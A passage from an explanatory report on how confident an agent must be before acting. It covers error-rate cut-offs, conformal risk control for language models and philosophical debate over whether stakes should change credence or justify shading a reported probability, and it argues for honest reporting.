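However, an error target can give a quite different cut-off from a required confidence, because it limits the average risk of the accepted cases rather than the risk of each one. Suppose the operator aims for a selective error rate of 5% instead of requiring 95% confidence in each change. In the earlier log of 200 changes, the 100 rated at 97% produced 3 failures. That leaves room for 13 of the changes rated at 80%, which would add about 2.6 failures, making 5.6 failures in 113 changes, or just under 5%. But each of those 13 changes is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 19 = −3 units, so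 together they cancel 39 of the 40 units gained from the others. In the formula that Franc and colleagues derive, too, the riskiest case accepted is at least as risky as the target, and usually riskier.

### Why a uniform discount changes nothing

When the operator sets the cut-off by looking at past results, only the order of the scores matters. Suppose the operator wants to make as many changes as possible with a selective error rate of at most 15%. In the table of ten, the right cut-off is 85%, which covers seven changes. If the operator had taken five points off every confidence out of caution, the seventh change would score 80%, so the right cut-off would be 80% and the same seven changes would go ahead. Dividing all the odds by 19 would make no difference either. The five-point discount did harm earlier only because the required confidence stayed fixed at 95%.

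Rabanser and Papernot point out that recalibration also leaves the set of accepted cases unchanged at a given coverage, if it keeps the order of the scores. They tested *temperature scaling*, a common correction that softens all of a model's probabilities by one factor, on a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling can reorder cases slightly, but in their tests it hardly changed the risk-coverage curve, even though it made the models much better calibrated. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the cases, helped most.

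A discount does matter if it changes the order of the cases. For example, rounding every confidence down to the nearest ten points creates ties, so the operator can no longer tell a change with 99% confidence from one with 92%. Discounting some kinds of case more than others can help, as the separate thresholds of Fumera and colleagues did, but it can also do harm.

Differences in stakes can also change the right order. A change that is 97% likely to work but would lose 49 units if it failed should come after one that is 96% likely to work and would lose only 4 units if it failed. Franc and colleagues therefore define the right order by expected loss, which the operator can calculate without changing the stated confidence.

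Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to rank its correct answers above its wrong ones by confidence. An earlier method rewarded the model with a version of the Brier score, which pushes confidence towards 1 for each correct answer and towards 0 for each wrong one. The confidences piled up at the extremes, so they couldn't be used to tell answers apart. The new method rewards the model for giving correct answers a confidence above a cut-off and wrong answers a confidence below it, where the cut-off comes from a whole batch of answers. On mathematics questions both models were right 73.1% of the time. But when the error rate among answered questions was held to 5%, the model trained with the old method could answer 0.8% of the questions, and the model trained with the new method could answer 42.4%. These figures use the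 best cut-off in hindsight, so they measure the quality of the ranking and not the coverage a user could have guaranteed.

### Cut-offs with a guarantee

A cut-off that worked on past cases may have done so by luck. In the table of ten, the top four changes all worked, but a true failure rate of 44% would produce four successes in a row about one time in ten. To rule out a failure rate above 5% with 90% confidence, the operator would need 45 successes without a failure. Trying many cut-offs and keeping the best one makes a lucky result more likely.

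Geifman and El-Yaniv deal with both problems. Their method sorts labelled cases by score and searches for a cut-off by repeatedly halving the range. At each step, it calculates the highest true error rate that is still plausible given the errors among the accepted cases, and compares this limit with the target. Because each step tests another cut-off, the method divides the permitted chance that the guarantee fails among all the steps. They tested it on a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories and gets about 93.5% of them right. With a target error rate of 1%, guaranteed with 99.9% probability, the method accepted 79% of new photographs, and 0.92% of those were wrong.

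*Conformal risk control* is a newer, simpler method that adds one imaginary worst-case result to the past cases. Suppose the operator wants at most a 20% chance that the next change both goes ahead and fails. With the cut-off at 85%, one of the ten past changes went ahead and failed. Adding the imaginary failure makes 2 in 11, or 18%, which is low enough. With the cut-off at 75%, the total would be 3 in 11, or 27%, so the operator chooses 85%.

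Both guarantees depend on the new cases resembling the old ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume that all cases come independently from the same source. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that the old and new cases were equally likely to come in any order.

The standard proof for conformal risk control works only if raising the cut-off never increases the risk being controlled. Raising the cut-off never increases the chance that a change goes ahead and fails, but it can increase the selective error rate. In the table of ten, raising it from 85% to 92% increases the selective error rate from 14.3% to 20%. Angelopoulos warns that the guarantee can then "fail arbitrarily badly", and proposes a correction based on how much the result changes when one case is left out. In a test with 1,000 labelled photographs and a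 target accuracy of 90%, the correction was only 0.006. Accuracy was just under 90% without it and just over 90% with it. The problem may therefore matter little when the scores rank the cases well, but Angelopoulos estimated the correction by resampling the data and leaves a proof that this works to future research.

### Guarantees for language models

The same flaw has been found in methods for language models. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, examined a method that picks the loosest cut-off that passes a test on labelled data. They constructed an exact counterexample in which this cut-off misses the target, even though all the cases come from the same source. Their replacement starts from a strict cut-off that separate data have shown to be safe, and loosens it by a limited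 number of cases. On three sets of questions, it let the models answer more than the strict cut-off alone did, but it could add few answers when the strict cut-off was only just safe. The guarantee is also an average over all possible labelled samples, so a particular cut-off can still miss the target.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes another repair, a method called COIN, which uses upper limits on the error rate much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares three repairs: changing the loss so that it moves in only one direction, relying on stability as Angelopoulos does, and adding a safety margin that covers a whole grid of cut-offs.

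No method can get around a weak model. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out the least a model must abstain. If it is wrong on a share μ of all cases and the target is α, it must abstain on at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of them. A model that is wrong 30% of the time has to skip at least 22% of cases to reach a 10% error rate, even if it skips only cases it would have got wrong. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of 20% or stricter. Depending on the statistical bound, only 51 to 80 of them earned a guarantee. These were fairly small open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and on one set of trivia questions they were wrong 80% of the time. Stronger models make fewer errors and so need to abstain less, but the calculation is worth doing before any other, since it needs only the model's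 error rate.

### When the new cases are different

In 2020, Kamath, Jia and Liang studied how a model should choose which questions to answer when it faces unfamiliar kinds of question, and the problem remains. Kotte took cut-offs set on one dataset and used them on another where the model's error rate was above the target. The cut-offs missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that keeps adjusting the cut-off as results come in also missed it in 14, at every speed of adjustment tried. A monitor that learned the right answer after every case correctly refused to certify any of the 16. But an agent often learns too late, or never, that it gave a wrong answer or deleted the wrong table.

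Moving the cut-off isn't always enough, because the ranking can get worse too. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly distorted photographs, and a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital. As the distortion grew stronger, the risk-coverage curve moved further from the ideal one, and abstaining no longer separated the easy cases from the hard ones.

The model that Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained on mathematics shows a similar decline. At a 5% error rate, its coverage fell from 42.4% on mathematics to 15.9% on general knowledge and reasoning. It also got fewer of those questions right, so some of the fall was unavoidable. But a perfect ranking would have allowed coverage of roughly 77% on mathematics and 56% on the other questions, so the model's coverage fell from a little over half of the possible maximum to less than a third.

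The database operator would have the same trouble with an unfamiliar type of database. Suppose it rates some changes to that database at 97%, but only 70% of them work. They would rank above familiar changes rated at 95% that nearly always work. Subtracting five points from every rating wouldn't change that order. Lowering only the ratings of the unfamiliar changes would correct it, but the operator needs some results from the new type of database to know how much to lower them.

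## Can the stakes change how strongly one should believe?

So far, this report has assumed that the operator's credence stays at 97% no matter how much harm a failure would do. Some philosophers think the stakes can change what a person knows or believes, and a few think the stakes can also change the person's credence. If the operator's credence should fall to 90% when an error would be disastrous, then writing 90% in the change request would be honest.

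*Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (Ross and Schroeder, 2011) describes two versions of a lunch. In both, Hannah makes three sandwiches and tells Sarah that the left one is peanut butter, the middle one is tuna and the right one is almond butter. In the first version, Sarah's friend Almira, who has no allergies, asks for almond butter, and Sarah gives her the sandwich on the right. In the second, the guest is Sarah's nephew Algernon, who slightly prefers almond butter to tuna but would die if he ate peanut butter. Sarah can recognise the tuna by sight but can't tell the other two apart, so she gives him the tuna.

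Many readers will feel that Sarah knows which sandwich is almond butter when Almira asks, but not when Algernon asks, even though her only evidence both times is Hannah's word.

*Pragmatic encroachment* is the thesis that practical factors, such as the harm that would result from being wrong, can affect whether someone knows a claim or can rationally believe it. One argument for it is that people can rationally act on what they know. Sarah can't rationally act as if the sandwich on the right were safe for Algernon, so she doesn't know that it is. *Purists* hold that only evidence and other truth-related factors matter. Jackson's *Belief and Credence* describes their reply that we might be confusing what Sarah can rationally believe with what she can rationally do, or with her duty to look for more evidence before she acts.

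### Does the bar rise or the credence fall?

Suppose Sarah is 97% sure that the sandwich on the right is almond butter. Gao's *Credal Pragmatism* distinguishes two accounts of how the stakes could make her lose that belief.

According to *threshold pragmatism*, her credence stays at 97%, but the threshold for outright belief (simply taking the claim to be true) rises. It might be 90% for Almira and 99.9% for Algernon. Gao attributes this account to Brian Weatherson and Dorit Ganson, among others. In Ganson's 2008 version, people believe something in a given situation only if their credence is high enough that they are willing to act on it in that situation. The threshold for belief then works much like the confidence required for action.

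According to *credal pragmatism*, which Gao defends, the bar stays where it was, say at 95%, and Sarah's credence falls below it.

Gao appeals partly to how people talk. If Almira visits first and Algernon later, it would sound odd for Sarah to say that she is as confident as before but no longer believes the claim. It would sound more natural for her to say that she is less confident. A referee objected that the oddness disappears if Sarah talks about what is "likely", and that it would be strange for her to call the claim less likely because so much is at stake. Gao answers that "likely" usually means probable given the evidence, and the evidence hasn't changed. That answer is a problem for anyone who wants to lower a stated confidence out of caution, because readers of a change request want to know how probable the claim is given the evidence.

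### The experiment with the digits

Gao's main evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Mayseless and Kruglanski published in 1987. Participants had to identify twelve digits that a device flashed very briefly, one at a time. They could repeat each flash as often as they liked before settling on an answer, and they rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every viewing. To make one group want to reach a conclusion, the researchers told them that people who form clear-cut opinions tend to be highly intelligent. They promised another group a very attractive reward, but only for getting all twelve digits right. A neutral group got no special instructions or reward.

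| Average | Pressure to conclude | Neutral | Pressure to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence after first viewing | 50.84 | 34.78 | 27.43 |
| Number of viewings | 3.24 | 5.14 | 18.28 |
| Final confidence | 78.03 | 57.98 | 90.8 |

The first row is the best evidence for credal pragmatism. After a single viewing, people with a reward at stake were about 7 points less confident than the neutral group and 23 points less confident than the group under pressure to conclude. Each viewing also changed their confidence less, by 13.46 points on average, compared with 20.44 in the neutral group and 38.49 in the group under pressure to conclude. The second comparison is harder to interpret, because people who view a digit eighteen times have less room to become more confident each time.

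Gao also argues against threshold pragmatism using the final confidence ratings. If people stop looking when their confidence reaches the threshold for belief, their final confidence should roughly match that threshold. The group under pressure to conclude should then have the lowest final confidence, but it finished 20 points above the neutral group and not significantly below the group under pressure to be accurate. In three experiments that Webster published in 1993, people under pressure to be accurate finished less confident than everyone else.

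However, people's final confidence may not show where their bar was. Someone whose confidence rises by almost 40 points at a time can finish far above a low bar, so the group under pressure to conclude could have had the lowest bar of the three and still finished at 78. The results would also fit a mixed view, in which the stakes change both the credence and the bar. Gao considers this view but prefers credal pragmatism, mainly because it is simpler.

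The ratings are stated confidences, which may differ from how confident the participants were. Someone who has just heard that intelligent people form clear-cut opinions has a reason to report a high number. Armendt (2007), in *Stake-Invariant Belief*, notes that the importance of a matter can affect how sure people say they are, perhaps without affecting the belief. Gao grants that self-reports are fallible but thinks sincere ratings are still evidence, and that a systematic gap between ratings and real confidence would need an explanation. The remark about intelligence could explain a gap in one group, but not why the promise of a reward lowered the ratings in another. Offering every group the same small side bet on each guess would have been a useful check.

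Confidence ratings alone also can't show which group was calibrated. If about 35% of first guesses were correct, the neutral group was calibrated and the reward made people underconfident. If only 27% were correct, the reward corrected their overconfidence.

The experiment also compared different people, each under one kind of pressure from the start, so it didn't test whether someone who is already confident becomes less so when the stakes rise, as Sarah is supposed to when Algernon arrives after Almira. *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment* (Schroeder, 2017) cites work by Kruglanski that suggests otherwise, since people tend to keep a belief they have formed even in a situation where others wouldn't form it.

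### Whether the credence ought to fall

Gao's thesis describes how people's beliefs work, so experiments confirming it would not by themselves show that a credence *should* fall when the stakes rise. There are good reasons to think it shouldn't.

The required confidence already rises with the stakes, so Sarah can protect Algernon without also lowering her credence, which would count the stakes twice. If almond butter instead of tuna is worth 1 unit to him and his death would be a loss of a million, she needs to be about 99.9999% sure the almond butter is safe, so at 97% she should serve the tuna. As Schroeder points out, a high credence doesn't become riskier when the stakes go up, because a rational decision uses it only to weight the outcomes.

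Schroeder also shows that a credence that changes with the stakes can lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose Sarah's credence that the sandwich is almond butter is 90% while Algernon is in the kitchen and 97% after he leaves, though she has learned nothing new about it. While he is there, she will pay 10 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if the sandwich isn't almond butter. Once he has gone, she will pay 97 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if it is. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $1.07 to get $1. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a *Dutch book*.

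Some philosophers doubt that losing money on bets shows anything wrong with the belief itself. But if Hannah is right about her sandwiches 97% of the time, whoever the guest is, Sarah's 90% would also be underconfident.

The credence should still change when news about the stakes is itself evidence, as it can be with live databases. In Armendt's example, John thinks quite differently about the chance of a storm once he learns that his sister is at sea in a small sailboat. But she may have gone out because she saw a good forecast, in which case the news should make John less confident that a storm is coming, even though it raises the stakes.

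### A defence for agents with limited time

Gao accepts that an ideally rational agent wouldn't let the stakes affect its credence, but argues that the habit can still be reasonable for people, who have limited time and energy and need some way of deciding when to stop collecting evidence. Feeling less sure keeps them looking when an error would be serious, and feeling surer lets them decide quickly when speed matters more than accuracy. The experiment fits this account well. The people with a reward at stake started out the least confident, looked at each digit eighteen times and finished at 90.8.

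An agent that can calculate expected results has the same reason to check further when the stakes are high, without changing its credence. Suppose the database operator is 97% confident that the deletion would work, would gain 1 unit if it did, and could first run a test that shows for certain whether it would. If a failure would lose 1 unit, the test raises the expected result by only 0.03, from 0.94 to 0.97. If a failure would lose 19, the test raises it by 0.57, from 0.40 to 0.97. If a failure would lose 49, the operator would abstain without the test and get nothing, so the test raises the expected result by the full 0.97.

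Gao's defence is therefore strongest for an agent that can't make this calculation, or has no time to. It also depends on the agent still being able to check something. If Hannah has gone and nobody can tell the sandwiches apart, feeling less sure won't help Sarah find better evidence.

Gao suggests that such an agent could still update its beliefs in a regular way, by giving evidence less weight when the stakes are high. But this would not always make the agent more cautious. If Hannah had said that the sandwich on the right was *peanut butter*, giving her word less weight would make Sarah less worried about serving it to Algernon. To be cautious, Sarah would have to discount only the reassuring evidence, which would be a bias.

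### Ramsey's bets

Frank Ramsey, who helped found the theory of subjective probability in the 1920s, defined degrees of belief in a way that rules out a credence that depends on the stakes. He took the strength of a belief to be how far a person is prepared to act on it, with bets as the simplest case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a version in which someone with credence q should accept either side of a bet that costs S × q and pays S if the claim is true, whatever the stake S. With a credence of 97%, Sarah should pay 97 cents for a chance at $1 and $970 for a chance at $1,000.

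Armendt quotes Ramsey's condition that a person be willing to bet "at the same odds for any stake". Ramsey measured the stake by what the person ultimately values, so if someone refuses the larger bet because losing $970 would ruin them, the refusal doesn't mean they are less confident.

Armendt calls a belief stake-sensitive if the same state of mind has different strengths at different stakes. A change of mind doesn't count, and neither does being more careful about what one does, says or pays attention to. Armendt leaves open whether a theory should allow stake-sensitive beliefs, and a definition can't show how real beliefs work.

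Armendt's *Pragmatic Interests and Imprecise Belief* describes a case in which a student asks you where in a paper Ramsey used a certain example, and you answer after a moment's thought. Then a radio quiz offers you an overseas holiday for answering the same question, and you start to wonder whether your answer is right. Your belief may have weakened, or you may just be thinking harder about it.

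The same paper describes a model by the economist Robert Nau in which credences are ranges that widen as the stakes grow. A person's credence might run from 50% to 60% with $20 at stake, and from 40% to 75% with $100 at stake. *Upping the Stakes and the Preface Paradox* similarly gives an agent a buying price and a selling price for bets of each size. The gap between them is wider when the evidence is thin for the amount at stake. An agent can then be certain at low stakes and less than certain at high ones without contradiction.

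These models avoid a problem with simply lowering one's credence. If Sarah lowers her credence that the sandwich is almond butter from 97% to 90%, she raises her credence that it is peanut butter from 3% to 10% and will overpay for bets on peanut butter, which is how she lost 7 cents. With a wider range, she becomes reluctant to bet large amounts on either side. So the best-developed theories of stake-sensitive belief support being less precise when more is at stake, but give little support to reporting 90% instead of 97%.

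Armendt (2018), in *Deliberation and Pragmatic Belief*, suspects that people have stake-sensitive beliefs but that these are often irrational. Beliefs about one's own coming choices may be an exception. A traveller who comes to see Aleppo as a better destination than Damascus may reasonably become more confident of going to Aleppo. Sarah's preferences don't affect what is in a sandwich, so they give her no similar reason to change her confidence about its contents.

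### Keeping the belief without relying on it

Threshold pragmatism and credal pragmatism both treat belief as a credence above some threshold. Ganson, in *Great Expectations*, now thinks this is too simple. Suppose a detective knows that one of 10,000 people on a cruise ship committed a murder. The ship's chef is 99.99% likely to be innocent, but the detective can't clear him on that basis, because the same reasoning would clear everyone on board. Then the detective finds the plumber's bloodstained tools in a place the chef could have reached more easily than most others. The probability that the chef is innocent falls to 99.91%, yet the detective can now believe he is innocent and let him go. A belief can become reasonable while its probability falls, so even if the stakes affect what Sarah may believe, it doesn't follow that they affect her credence.

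Jackson discusses a view called *dualism*, on which people have both beliefs and credences, neither reduces to the other, and the two serve different purposes. Suppose you have seen your office mate's coat and backpack. If a friend casually asks whether she is in today, you can rely on your belief and say yes. If the police are investigating a murder and need a list of everyone in the building, you should rely on your credence instead, because you never saw her. You can keep the belief without relying on it. On this account, the stakes affect whether you should rely on your belief or your credence, but they don't change the credence itself.

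Ross and Schroeder are also dualists. They think believing something involves, at least in part, a disposition to treat it as true in one's reasoning, which saves the effort of weighing every remote possibility. High stakes can override that disposition. Schroeder would refuse to bet his life against a penny that his name is Mark, though he would still believe that it is.

### High and low stakes at once

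Almira and Algernon might also come to lunch on the same day and both ask for almond butter. Sarah would then face both low and high stakes on the same claim at the same time.

This lunch is a problem for credal pragmatism. Suppose a third guest gets only a mild rash from peanuts, so a credence of 95% would be enough for them. If Sarah's credence falls to 90% for everyone, that guest gets tuna just because Algernon is at the table. If she instead has a credence of 97% for Almira and 90% for Algernon, she can't say how likely the sandwich is to contain peanuts. Gao could reply that the theory only describes people, and people might well get muddled at such a lunch. But an agent that has to give several readers one number can't use the theory as a model.

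Threshold pragmatism works for decisions about the food, because the credence stays at 97% and each guest has a separate required confidence. It has trouble with belief, because 97% is enough to count as believing when the guest is Almira but not when it's Algernon. Armendt quotes the philosopher Michael Bratman, who says a reasonable person doesn't believe something relative to one context and not another at the same time.

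The same trouble can arise over time. Schroeder imagines Sam on a Ferris wheel, 98% sure throughout that her seat belt would hold her if she leaned out. She believes that it would whenever she nears the ground, but stops believing it whenever she nears the top. So at the bottom she expects that within minutes, without any new evidence, she will give up a belief she takes to be true. Schroeder proposes treating a belief as a long-term policy and judging it by all the occasions on which a person might rely on it. One dangerous lunch then makes little difference. But someone who might need antibiotics at any time in their life should want strong evidence before believing that they aren't allergic to penicillin. In *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) also let practical factors shift a kind of threshold for belief, though not in the way that defenders of encroachment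 propose.

Nau's ranges can cover both guests, since each stake has its own range. But anyone reading Sarah's figures would need to know which stake each one was for.

A dualist can easily explain the lunch case. Sarah can rely on her belief when she serves Almira and on her credence when she thinks about Algernon, and her credence is 97% in both cases. If Algernon's mother asks Sarah how sure she is about the sandwich, Sarah can say 97%, and his mother can decide that isn't nearly enough.

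## May an adviser shade a probability to protect the listener?

Algernon's mother can decide well because Sarah tells her the honest figure. Advisers often doubt that their listeners will decide well. A toxicologist who is 70% sure that a pollutant causes cancer may expect a minister to ignore "70%" and be tempted to say 90%. An engineer who is 97% sure that a repaired bridge will hold may say 90% so that nobody reopens it too soon. Both advisers are shading, which means they report a figure other than their credence because they fear what the listener will do with the honest one.

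### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

The philosophical debate began with Rudner (1953), who argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't keep moral judgments out of their work, because part of that work is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can be less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

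Philosophers call this the *argument from inductive risk*. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. As it stands, the argument supports raising the required confidence, but it doesn't justify shading the probability. A chemist can demand more evidence about the drug without misstating how strong the present evidence is.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should assign probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Suppose a laboratory has tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and is 99% sure that the batch contains no live virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine, and a 99% probability may be high enough for pet monkeys but not for children. If the laboratory only accepts or rejects the hypothesis, its answer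 will then be wrong for one of the two uses.

A laboratory might try to avoid this by applying the strictest standard that any user could need. Jeffrey objected that the verdict would then be wrong for everyone with less at stake, and shading a probability has the same problem. Suppose the vet needs to be 95% sure and the doctor 99.99% sure. If the laboratory is 99% sure but reports 90% out of concern for the children, the doctor refuses the batch, as they would have done at 99%. The vet now refuses it too, so the only effect of the caution is that the monkeys go without a vaccine that was good enough for them.

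Shading the probability would help the children only if the doctor were careless enough to inject them at 99%. Even then, the laboratory would do better to make a separate decision for each use, which Jeffrey also allows. Reporting "99% likely to be free of live virus, but not safe enough for children" protects the children and still gives the vet a usable number.

Jeffrey admitted that his proposal had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities, and it would be hard to carry out even with one. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, in which physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without assigning them probabilities.

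### Is the probability itself a judgment?

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted another hypothesis, that its probability is p. So if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, reporting a probability does too.

Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. The philosopher Heather Douglas thinks this leads to a regress in which each probability needs a further probability. Henschen (2021) argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that a regress is unlikely, because assigning a probability differs from accepting a claim about that probability. For instance, the database operator can use a probability of 97% to weigh the gain against the loss without first deciding whether "my credence should be 97%" is true.

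Douglas makes a more practical version of the point. Any estimate of uncertainty is itself somewhat uncertain, and an adviser who publishes the estimate has judged that the remaining doubt doesn't matter much. That judgment depends on what would happen if the estimate were wrong.

This seems right, but it gives little support to shading. The stakes can give the toxicologist a reason to run another study before reporting, or to add that the 70% rests on two small trials, but they don't make 90% a better estimate than 70%. Under a proper scoring rule, the adviser still does best to report their credence, however much harm an error would do.

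Values can also affect the evidence before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas's main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause liver cancer in rats. Pathologists classify tissue samples, some of which are borderline. A pathologist who worries most about public health may count the borderline samples as malignant, while one who worries about needless regulation may count them as harmless. Suppose 10 of 50 exposed rats clearly have tumours and another 6 are borderline. The cancer rate is 20% or 32%, depending on the pathologist, and a reader who sees only the final figure can't tell how the pathologist counted the borderline cases.

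Henschen suggests using upper and lower limits in such cases. Here the pathologist would report a rate between 20% and 32%, so the reader could see how much depends on the doubtful samples.

### Rounding to a public scale

Advisers rarely report an exact credence, and instead use words or broad categories. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, uses this to revive Rudner's conclusion. An adviser whose credence falls between "medium" and "high" confidence must pick one, and Steele argues that the choice commits the adviser to a view about which mistake would be worse. Steele also strengthens Rudner's fallback by distinguishing private decisions from public ones, since publishing a figure is a choice even if forming a credence isn't.

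The best-known public scale belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, sets out the version from the panel's fifth assessment:

| Probability | Term the authors use |
|---|---|
| At least 99% | Virtually certain |
| At least 90% | Very likely |
| At least 66% | Likely |
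| Between 33% and 66% | About as likely as not |
| At most 33% | Unlikely |
| At most 10% | Very unlikely |
| At most 1% | Exceptionally unlikely |

Suppose an adviser is 89% sure that a coastal town will flood within thirty years, and can use only these terms. Strictly, 89% is "likely". But a reader who takes the middle of each range will interpret "likely" as 83% and "very likely" as 95%, both 6 points off. Steele's argument is strongest here, because accuracy doesn't favour either term and the adviser might reasonably choose between them by considering the harm from a flood.

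Steele's argument doesn't apply much beyond such ties. At 97%, "very likely" is clearly closer than "likely", and an adviser who chose "likely" anyway would mislead the reader by 14 points. An adviser who can write "89%" has no tie to break. The gaps in the scale roughly set how far value judgments can move the stated probability, so Steele's argument is also a reason to use a finer scale. Coarse terms can also be too imprecise to act on. The database operator's colleague, who needs 95% confidence, can't act on "very likely" because it covers both 91% and 99%.

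One advantage of coarse terms, though, is that they depend less on how a model was built. Climate models contain many choices that the evidence doesn't settle, such as how to represent clouds. The philosopher Eric Winsberg has argued that social values influence those choices and therefore the resulting probabilities. Parker replies that practical matters, such as which computer code a team already has, may determine many of those choices instead. She adds that a slightly different set of model results would change a precise probability but would usually leave a finding in the same category.

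Parker also thinks that nobody understands the climate well enough to justify a probability of 38% over 37% or 39%. In its fourth assessment, the IPCC judged it "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%, that warming would fall between 40% below and 60% above the average of the leading models. For some emission scenarios, this range was wider than ranges to which individual studies had given 90%. The experts had lowered the confidence because they knew the studies left out some sources of uncertainty, which would have justified the discount even if warming were harmless.

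### Saying what makes the listener accurate

Some philosophers argue that advisers should say whatever they expect to make the listener's credences most accurate. If accuracy is measured by squared error, as in the Brier score, an adviser who is 70% sure should try to bring the listener as close to 70% as possible. Steele's adviser can then choose a term without weighing the harm from a flood, unless two terms would be equally misleading.

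The view sometimes permits an adviser to say something other than their credence. If a minister treats every figure above 60% as certain, the toxicologist may do better to say that the pollutant could easily turn out to be harmless. An adviser may also leave out qualifications that would only confuse, as an astronomer does in a public lecture. But the aim must always be for the listener to end up with the right probability, and the adviser would say the same thing if the pollutant caused only a mild headache. The view therefore doesn't permit an adviser whose credence is 70% to say 90% to a minister who would understand 70% correctly.

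One objection is that making a listener's beliefs more accurate might sometimes require a lie. Suppose a stubborn minister doubts that a pollutant is toxic, although nearly all the evidence shows that it is, and asks whether any evidence points the other way. Answering "no" might make the minister's belief more accurate, but the answer would be false. Defenders can reply that exposed lies destroy trust and so make future listeners less accurate. That reply doesn't cover a lie that nobody will ever discover, so it seems better to rule lies out.

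The case against shading a probability to get a better policy is partly about democracy. A minister can listen to a campaigner's moral arguments and reject them, but can't do the same with a moral judgment hidden inside a toxicologist's probability. The minister can't sensibly ignore the toxicologist either, since the decision depends on the facts. So the toxicologist's view about how to trade health against jobs affects the law, although nobody elected the toxicologist. If the toxicologist instead says "70%, and I think you should ban it", the minister still gets the advice but can accept the probability and reject the recommendation.

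Telling the listener afterwards that a probability was shaded doesn't help much. A minister who learns that a toxicologist "erred on the side of caution" rarely knows by how much. If the minister knew the exact amount, they could recover the original estimate, and the shading would no longer protect anyone.

### One standard for every reader

Public statements raise a further problem, because the people making them don't know who will read them. The philosopher Stephen John argues that scientists who address the public should apply a fixed, high standard of evidence, whatever the likely consequences of a particular claim. Readers have different values and decisions to make, so no scientist can adjust one statement to suit them all, but nearly everyone can rely on a claim that meets a strict, fixed standard. Similarly, criminal courts have moral reasons for requiring proof beyond reasonable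 doubt, but jurors don't change that standard according to what they think of the punishment in a particular case.

Jeffrey's objection to strict standards applies here too. A claim that is 85% likely may fail the test even though a town urgently needs it to plan its sea wall. John's proposal works best as a rule for what scientists assert outright, with the probabilities published alongside for anyone who can use them. Scientists' silence about a claim then doesn't suggest that it is improbable.

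Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, instead tries to satisfy everyone by weakening each claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. A scientist might give a range, list what the evidence can't rule out, or write "if we assume this model, then..." instead of "dioxins cause cancer at this dose". Betz wants such statements to be as secure as "coal burns" or "Africa is larger than Australia", which decision makers take for granted. He points to the IPCC's guidance for its authors, which distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from the lowest, where authors report only that a process is poorly understood, to the highest, where they give a full probability distribution.

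Unlike shading, this kind of hedging is honest. An operator with a credence of 97% can truthfully write "at least 90%", whereas "90%" would be a misreport. But the hedged report can be just as unhelpful, since a colleague who needs 95% confidence to act still doesn't know whether to go ahead.

Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, mainly object that very few claims about climate, vaccines or child development are as certain as "coal burns", so hedging to that level could make forecasts too vague to be useful. A climate forecast might give only a range of −5°C to 15°C for the change in average temperatures over the next century. They also cite the objection that calling a doubt "reasonable" is itself a value judgment. They still favour hedging in many cases because governments use scientific claims to justify laws that bind everyone, and so, they argue, those claims should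 rest on standards that the public shares. When a claim depends on a standard that many people reject, a hedge can make that clear.

### Can an adviser separate belief from caution?

All these proposals assume that advisers can separate what they believe from what they fear. Winsberg (2024) doubts this in *Managing Values in Science*. He imagines a pedestrian asking a truck expert whether there is time to cross the road before a truck arrives. A yes-or-no answer depends on both when the truck will arrive and how much worse it is to be hit than to wait. The expert may see that the answer is no without knowing how much each factor contributed. Winsberg concludes that scientists can't separate out their values for policymakers to remove or replace.

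This is a strong argument against relying on advisers to declare how far they have shaded. The argument matters less where somebody can check the advice against results. If the truck expert gives probabilities for hundreds of crossings, and pedestrians make it 97% of the time when the expert says 97%, then fear isn't distorting the numbers much. Nobody can run that check on a forecast for the year 2100. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* draws a similar boundary, saying that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where the choice of method adds little further uncertainty and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the reported uncertainty.

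A 2026 talk at the Australasian Association of Philosophy pointed out that scientists also help decide which actions and outcomes policymakers consider. A worried adviser can therefore protect people honestly by proposing a safer option. The bridge engineer can report 97% and propose opening one lane to light traffic for a month. Unlike reporting a false 90%, this would reduce the loss if the repair fails.

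### What happens to numbers with caution built in

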